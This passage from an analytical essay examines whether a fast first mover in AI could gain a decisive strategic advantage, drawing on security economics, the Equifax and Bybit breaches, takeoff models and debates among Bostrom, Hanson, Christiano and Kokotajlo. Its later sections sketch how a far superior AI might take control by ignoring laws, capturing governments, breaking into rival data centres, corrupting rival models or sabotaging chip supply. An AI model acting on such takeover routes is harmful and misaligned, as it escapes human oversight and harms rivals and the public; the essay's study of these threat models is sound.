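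The defender could also have avoided the unlimited result by dividing the same total improvement differently. Cosandal and colleagues show that, for a fixed sum of δ and μ, the defender does best when discovery and spare patching are equal. In the check, moving 0.7 from patching to discovery would raise discovery and lower spare patching to 2.3 each, above the attacker growth of 2. This assumes that the same amount of improvement takes the same resources in discovery as in patching.

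*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) favours investing in response over discovery when attacks are very cheap. In its model, the defender chooses how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how hard to try. At the lowest attack cost considered, the defender does best by putting all additional investment into faster response. The expected time under compromise is then 0.30, compared with 0.79 when the defender invests only in discovery. An organisation would have to measure its own delays and costs to know whether to prioritise response or discovery.

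Real repair times are less favourable than Cosandal and colleagues assume. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long repairs were much more common than an exponential distribution predicts. With such a long tail, any steady exponential growth in attackers would make the expected number of exploits infinite. But attackers don't multiply forever, and when Cosandal and colleagues let interest in a flaw fade with time, the expected number stays finite. The threshold is therefore more useful as a warning that the slowest-repaired flaws may cause most of the damage than as a forecast of endless attacks.

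### When more searching helps the attacker or the defender

AI lets both sides search for more flaws as well as work faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask whether attack or defence benefits when both sides invest more. For zero-days, they assume a program with N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, independently of each other. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

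A × (N − D) / N.

In a program with 100 flaws, if each side finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90, it falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it falls to zero. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who misses fewer of the flaws the attacker finds.

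Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in land invasions. A small defending army leaves gaps in its line where an attacker can concentrate forces, but a large enough one can cover the whole front. They doubt that missile defence eventually favours the defender in this way. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, one missile in ten gets through on average, so 100 missiles against 100 interceptors do ten times as much damage as ten against ten. Launching enough interceptors to block every path might not work, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

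In software, the advantage shifts towards defence only if defenders can find nearly all the flaws. The formula assumes that no new flaws appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour defence in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers add them. Defenders also benefit if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. The seven AI models that searched Windows mostly found different ones, which suggests that defenders of large, old programs are still far from finding every flaw.

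The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but the defender still has to repair it. If the defender repairs only a share f of its findings in time, the attacker can use

A × (1 − f × D / N)

flaws. With f = 0.2, an attacker who finds all 100 flaws can still use 80 of them, even if the defender has found all 100 too. When both sides search equally hard, more searching never starts to favour the defender unless f is above one half.

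Early figures from Project Glasswing were far below that. According to the dashboard Lang quotes, as of 22 May 2026 Anthropic knew of patches for only about 6% of the flaws it had reported to open-source projects, though maintainers still had time to patch more.

### Organisations that do not keep up

Garfinkel and Dafoe study what happens when both sides invest more, but many organisations invest little in security whatever attackers do. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, call these trailing-edge organisations, which rely on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. In the worked example, installing updates within two weeks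 would already be slightly too slow against computing that is ten times faster.

Spending little on security has often been a reasonable gamble, because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Suppose that breaking into a small firm earns an attacker $1,000 on average but takes $3,000 worth of skilled work, so nobody motivated by money would try it. If AI agents can do the same work for $100, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's defences are no worse. Murphy and Stone expect AI to increase the number of attacks further by letting less skilled people carry them out and by making attackers harder to identify.

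Large companies can also be trailing-edge organisations. On 6 March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. The credit agency Equifax told its staff and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old application. Attackers broke in through it on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice them for another 76 days. By then they had copied the records of about 148 million Americans.

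Equifax had the information it needed to prevent the break-in. Years earlier, an internal audit had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of its systems, but the company did not act on the advice. The patch was available more than two months before the break-in, so writing it faster would not have helped.

Murphy and Stone make the same point about AI tools that write patches. Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in widely used software, reports that the makers repair 96.9% of them before its disclosure deadline. Much of the delay comes afterwards, when other organisations install the repair. AI that keeps an inventory of a company's systems could help more, and might have found Equifax's forgotten application. But each company would have to connect such a tool to its own mix of old and new systems, which takes money and staff that trailing-edge organisations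 lack.

These organisations do benefit when their suppliers use AI to make safer products, especially if the supplier runs the software and can patch it without waiting for customers. In August 2025, Murphy and Stone expected this to help only partly, because most code in use was old and AI was worse at reworking it than at writing new code. That may now be too pessimistic, since engineers have used AI agents in 2026 to rewrite very large programs within days or months. Organisations still have to install a rewritten program before it protects them.

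Murphy and Stone support their forecast with arguments and past cases rather than measurements of AI-driven attacks. The PaperCut campaign a year later, in which half of the victims were schools, fits their forecast well. It shows that small organisations can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack, although one campaign can't show how common such attacks will become.

### Gains that outlast the window

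A fast response does little good if the attacker has already made an irreversible gain. For example, an eavesdropper who records encrypted traffic can keep trying to decrypt it long after the victim has switched to better encryption.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how briefly attackers can have access. Bybit kept a large sum in a cold wallet, a store whose keys stay offline. Several employees had to approve each transfer through a service called Safe{Wallet}. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, attackers tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer earlier that month, took over the developer's computer and stole temporary keys to Safe{Wallet}'s cloud account.

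On 19 February the attackers replaced a file on Safe{Wallet}'s website with a malicious version aimed at Bybit's cold wallet, SecurityWeek reports. Investigators found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems. Two days later Bybit's employees approved what looked like a routine transfer. They did not check its full details on their hardware devices, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, and the money went to the attackers.

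Clean versions of the file were back on the website two minutes after the theft, according to the forensic firm Sygnia, quoted in Daily Security Review's *Lazarus Group Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Hack*. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reports that the malicious code had been there for about two days. Removing it sooner after the transfer would not have saved any money, because neither Bybit nor Safe{Wallet} could cancel a completed transfer.

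The thieves still had to turn the cryptocurrency into money they could spend. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea and listed dozens of addresses that had held the stolen funds. The FBI asked exchanges and other services to block transactions from them. By then the thieves had converted some of the funds into Bitcoin and other currencies and spread them over thousands of addresses. Blocking could make part of the money harder to use, but investigators had to trace each new address.

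Defenders can lengthen the conversion time instead of responding faster. If Bybit had required a 24-hour delay before any large transfer from the cold wallet, and someone had used that time to check the transaction on a separate system, the attackers would have had to keep their access hidden for another day. The delay would work equally well against a much faster attacker, because better computers can't shorten it. It would also hold up every legitimate transfer, so an exchange could use it only for money that customers don't need immediately.

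## Whether a fast first mover could gain a decisive advantage

The Bybit thieves made a permanent gain within two days, but Bybit and everyone else could still respond to their next attack. A decisive strategic advantage would leave no rival able to respond. People who think an AI project could gain one usually expect AI to start improving much faster, which would turn a small lead in time into a huge lead in ability.

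### The length of the lead and the length of takeoff

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the rise from human-level AI to far superior AI a takeoff. He compares its length with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If takeoff lasts ten years, both projects go through it together, and the leader may never get far ahead.

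Bostrom estimates typical gaps from six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country followed after roughly 49 months with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. The gap was only about four months for satellites and for intercontinental missiles, and one month for human spaceflight. These gaps are longer than a takeoff of days or weeks but shorter than one of decades.

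A single project can win even if takeoff lasts longer than its lead, provided that most of the progress comes at the end. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts 12 months and the leader is six months ahead. In the first nine months, the AI improves until it contributes more to its own improvement than people do, and in the final three-month phase it reaches strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months from starting that final phase. With a lead of two weeks, which is closer to the public leads of 2026, the follower would be about 11 weeks into the 13-week final phase when the leader finished.

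Bostrom illustrates the final phase with a simple equation for capability, I:

dI/dt = (c + I) × I.

Here c is the effort people contribute, and the I in the brackets is the AI's contribution. The second I means that improvement gets easier as the system gets better. While people do nearly all the work, capability doubles every 18 months. Once the AI contributes as much as they do, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 18 months of that point.

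Suppose a rival follows the same curve one month behind. When the leader's AI first contributes as much as its human developers, it is about 8% more capable than the rival's. When the leader's AI has improved a thousandfold from there, the rival's has improved only about 25-fold, so the leader's is 40 times as capable even though the rival is still one month behind.

This result depends on improvement getting steadily easier. If improvement stayed equally hard, an AI that did all its own research would grow exponentially, and a one-month lead would always put it ahead by the same percentage. Bostrom offers the equation only as an illustration and notes that it must fail near physical limits.

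He also argues that imitation may stop helping a follower who is too far behind, much as a cyclist loses the shelter of the riders in front. The leader may have moved to a technology that the follower can't yet use. An AI that did its own research could also keep secrets better than a company, since it would have no employees for competitors to hire away.

*The Polarity Problem* makes a similar comparison, but measures how quickly the first system gains power rather than how quickly it becomes intelligent. This is closer to the conversion time, because an AI could become highly intelligent in a week and still need a year to gain control of anything.

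### Leaks, trade and the size of the rest of the world

In a long debate with the AI theorist Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson disputed Yudkowsky's view that a single project could win. Hanson expects many projects to advance together, because useful innovations leak and each project borrows from the others. He also doubts that one insight can put a project far ahead. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, quotes his recollection that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of overall design make a huge difference, and that getting many details right mattered more.

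Hanson left the field long before modern AI. OpenAI's reasoning models have since shown that a new training method can make a large difference, which counts against his view of innovation. But his view of rivals is supported by how quickly DeepSeek caught up with the first of those models, in only four months.

In a guest contribution to Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that a small group with better technology still does less research than the rest of the world, unless its technology makes up for its size. He estimates that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, its output would be worth only $10 trillion a year, a modest share of the world's. A company that spends $100 billion a year would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same output.

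Christiano also expects the leader to sell its technology, because a technology earns more when more people use it. A project that keeps its discoveries to itself gives up income that its competitors can spend on research and chips. But a project can sometimes sell the use of a discovery without revealing it, as Google does with its search engine.

One reader objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can control the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano replied that theft works only for a project that is better at it than everyone else, and that governments would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to seize theirs. But he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if the world didn't expect it. They disagree mainly about how likely such a jump is.

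### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

In 2019 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single project could gain a decisive advantage even without a sudden jump. He started from Christiano's own scenario of a gradual takeoff, which would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times as fast.

Kokotajlo thought that in the industrial era a lead of 30 years would have been enough to conquer the world. For example, he believed that the Germany of 1939 could have defeated all the countries of 1910 together. One reader objected that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel, because the economy of 1910 could not have supplied them. If 30 years was enough at the old pace, 3 years should be enough when progress is 10 times as fast, and 0.3 years when it is 100 times as fast. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

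The leader would also have to keep its lead. In Kokotajlo's toy model, several projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. A project discovers ideas faster when it has more ideas to use, counting both public ones and its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard therefore discovers ideas fastest, and its hoard grows fastest. Because it can use everything others publish, it does not have to outpace the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly, since they depend on people. Assuming a gradual takeoff, he put the chance that a project would become able to take over the world at 30% or more.

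Kokotajlo later withdrew this argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he explains that his "big mistake" was to confuse a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has hoarded 90 ideas and a rival discovers 30 a year, the rival is three years behind. But if public progress lets everyone discover ideas ten times as fast, the rival can find those 90 ideas in less than four months. The leader would then need 900 hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead.

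Kokotajlo compares the projects to two cars speeding up on a motorway ramp. If each accelerates only with its own engine, the car that started three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, and the distance between them grows. But if 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally, the lead in seconds shrinks sharply.

The correction leaves the leader in roughly the same position. If every project moves ten times faster, the leader needs only a tenth of the lead in time, but its existing lead also shrinks to a tenth. A project that had a three-year lead and needed 30 years now has 0.3 years and needs 3. As with attack and response, a general speed-up by itself favours nobody. The leader benefits only from progress that happens inside its own project and does not spread to rivals.

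Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive during a gradual takeoff, and that such leads are common today. He gave up the claim that a leader could easily keep such a lead for several years. He added that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage.

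Kokotajlo also disagreed with Christiano about what small groups could do. Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not need to fight its government if it could take control of the government through AI-aided lobbying and political campaigns. He cites the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru as evidence that a few hundred people can defeat an empire. Critics point out that the Spaniards also had many local allies and that the diseases they brought killed much of the population. Kokotajlo answers that an AI could find human allies too.

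### When AI does the research on AI

If AI did most AI research, it could produce the kind of internal progress that Kokotajlo's corrected argument requires. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological progress into years or even months.

Forecasters have disagreed about how soon full automation would follow partial automation. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) estimated the time between AI that can do 20% of AI research and AI that can do all of it. It gave about a 10% chance that the transition would take less than one year, a 30% chance of less than three years and a 70% chance of less than ten. These estimates predate the AI agents that now do much of the work in leading companies, so they mainly show how uncertain the question looked in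 2023.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated in 2025 how much automation might speed up software progress. According to *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which uses their figures, recent software improvements have been worth a doubling of computing power about every six months. Automated research might make that progress three to six times as fast.

Suppose automation makes the leader's progress four times as fast, with a doubling every six weeks. If the nearest rival takes a year to automate its own research, the leader gains eight doublings and the rival two, so the leader's advantage in software grows 64-fold. If the rival follows after three months, the advantage grows less than threefold. If it follows after two weeks, the advantage grows by 17%. Once the rival has automated its research, both improve at the same rate, unless the extra software itself makes research faster.

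Even an efficient program needs chips to run on and experiments to learn from. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* accepts that a country six months behind could have no hope of catching up after a sufficiently fast takeoff. But it is sceptical that AI will improve so abruptly while computing power often limits progress.

### When an economic lead widens

A leader might also pull ahead without an explosion in AI research. Tobias Sytsma's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026) uses a model of two competing economies to examine when a temporary lead in AI becomes lasting economic dominance.

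The leader's better AI spreads more widely through its economy. Wider use provides data and experience, which improve the AI further. It also brings in extra income to pay for more chips, which allow still wider use. Imitation by rivals counteracts these effects, as does slower adoption once most businesses use AI.

If chips are plentiful, two equations describe the contest:

- change in x = λx × x + β × z
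- change in z = ρ × x + λz × z

Here x is the leader's advantage in the quality of its AI and z its advantage in how widely it uses AI, both as logarithms. β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ how much better technology widens its use. λx and λz are negative if each advantage fades by itself. In that case, the lead widens when

β × ρ > λx × λz.

For example, suppose the leader is 1.5 times as good on both measures and both advantages fade at 20% a year (λx and λz are −0.2). If the feedback strengths β and ρ are 0.1, the lead shrinks to about 1.2 times after seven years. If they are 0.3, it grows to about 2.25 times after seven years and 5 times after fourteen. A modest change in the strength of the feedback therefore determines whether the follower catches up. But rivals would have years to notice such a lead, compared with days or weeks in Bostrom's fast takeoff.

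A shortage of chips slows the leader, because it can't use AI more widely than its chips allow. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, λx and λz are −0.15, β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4, so the lead would widen if chips were plentiful (0.08 against 0.0225). With too few chips, the lead widens only if

β × μ > λx × (λh + μ),

where μ measures how strongly extra income increases the stock of chips, and λh how quickly an advantage in chips fades. In this scenario μ is 0.05 and λh is −0.15, which gives 0.01 against 0.015, so the lead stays limited. If the leader turned twice as much of its extra income into chips, it would pull away despite the shortage. Slow financial markets delay the widening of the income gap but can't prevent it.

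Self-improving AI makes λx positive, so the lead compounds. Sytsma sets the upper limit for λx at 0.5 a year, using Eth and Davidson's estimates and his own assumptions about how much of the progress matters and how much rivals fail to copy. His calculation gives the speed at which a leader pulls away, but the model multiplies that number by the existing gap. As a result, a large lead grows faster than the calculation supports, and a small one grows more slowly.

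Sytsma then simulated thousands of combinations of values, chosen at random from wide ranges. Five-eighths of the range for λx is positive. This and the ranges for the other three terms cause about 95% of the combinations to produce a widening lead when chips are plentiful. The simulations can therefore show which mechanisms lead to dominance, but not how likely dominance is.

The model also assumes that AI can completely replace human workers and reliably does what its owners want. Sytsma finds that a follower can often delay or prevent dominance that comes from wider use and investment, but can do little to stop it when it comes from self-improving AI and the gap is already large. Even a hundredfold gap in income, his threshold for extreme dominance, would give the leader the means to dominate but would not show that it could disarm a nuclear power.

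### Four years of nuclear monopoly

The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to take control of the world, and people disagree about whether it could have.

One view is that the American nuclear monopoly ended before the United States could build enough bombs and aircraft to exploit it. In mid-1948 the country still had fewer than 100 bombs, each about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, and slow bombers would have had to carry them past Soviet fighters. The Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the destruction of several cities might not have defeated it.

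The other view is that the United States chose not to try. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching an attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1946 the American government instead proposed handing nuclear technology to an international agency, but Stalin refused. Bostrom thinks the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to build one. He lists reasons governments hold back, such as moral rules, uncertainty and an unwillingness to risk everything, but an AI might have none of these.

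If the first view is right, the case is a reason not to assume that a new weapon brings domination, but it applies less to software, which its owner can copy in minutes. If the second is right, the case shows only that one government held back, which is little evidence of what a government with different aims, or an AI, would do.

### Where the analogy with earlier cases could fail

Leads in trading, cryptography and software security were short partly because rivals were nearly equal and competed for many small prizes, the basic rules stayed the same, and no leader could stop the others from responding. A far superior AI might change any of these conditions.

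#### Near equality

In the races to trade London shares, the winner was typically only microseconds ahead of the runner-up, who could buy the same equipment. But a follower facing a far superior AI might be unable to understand the leader's methods even after stealing them, in which case it could not catch up by copying them.

One argument against a decisive advantage is that a thief with enough chips can run a stolen system without understanding it. Today's leading AI companies are also nearly equal, so something else would first have to put one of them ahead. While that was happening, rivals could still copy, hire and invest as they do now.

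#### Many small prizes

A trading firm that lost one small race could soon enter another, but there might be no second race if the prize were control of the world. An advantage lasting a few days could then be enough, which favours the leader if a single action can win the prize.

Taking control would probably require many actions, such as obtaining money, chips, weapons and the cooperation of officials. Rivals could interfere with each of these, and faster computers would speed up only some of them. Grace adds that AI could become more capable than all of humanity without giving any one actor control. If a developer sells copies to thousands of customers, the copies will pursue thousands of different goals.

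A single prize also changes how rivals behave beforehand. A government that expects to lose everything has reason to take risks early.

#### Rules that hold

High-frequency traders did not cut each other's cables, and exchanges honoured the trades that snipers won. Computer criminals broke the law, but the courts, companies and governments that supported their victims kept working. A far superior AI might ignore laws and contracts, or gain control of the institutions that enforce them, and then take what it needed without earning it.

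Governments can break rules too, and at first they would have more force than any AI company. Bostrom expects them to nationalise promising projects at home and to steal or even destroy projects abroad. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) argues that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so democracies must stay ahead of China. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman reply that this belief makes a race extremely dangerous, because a country that expects its rival to gain such an advantage has a reason to go to war before that happens. They call this a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

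A breakdown of rules hurts the leader while others can still seize or destroy its AI, but helps the leader if the AI becomes strong enough to resist them.

#### The ability to respond

Neither Spread Networks nor the people attacking PHP could stop others from responding, whether by building microwave towers or by writing a patch. A superior AI might be able to, by breaking into rival data centres, corrupting rivals' models or sabotaging their chip supply. This would help the leader more than any of the other changes. If no rival can respond, the leader keeps its advantage and will succeed even if it is slow to turn that advantage into a decisive one.

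To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would have to stop nearly all of its rivals. If it had ten serious rivals and a 90% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, its chance of disabling all ten would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. Many rivals would also have offline backups, and nobody can recall open-weight models that thousands of people have already downloaded, although those models are months behind the best.

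However, if rivals all use the same operating systems, chips and network equipment, one unknown flaw could expose them all at once. Copies of an older model are also little use to a rival that has lost the data centres to run it. Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle for the leader, because their owners can retaliate without an equally good AI. Even if the leader disabled every competing laboratory, a rival with a working nuclear arsenal could still attack it.
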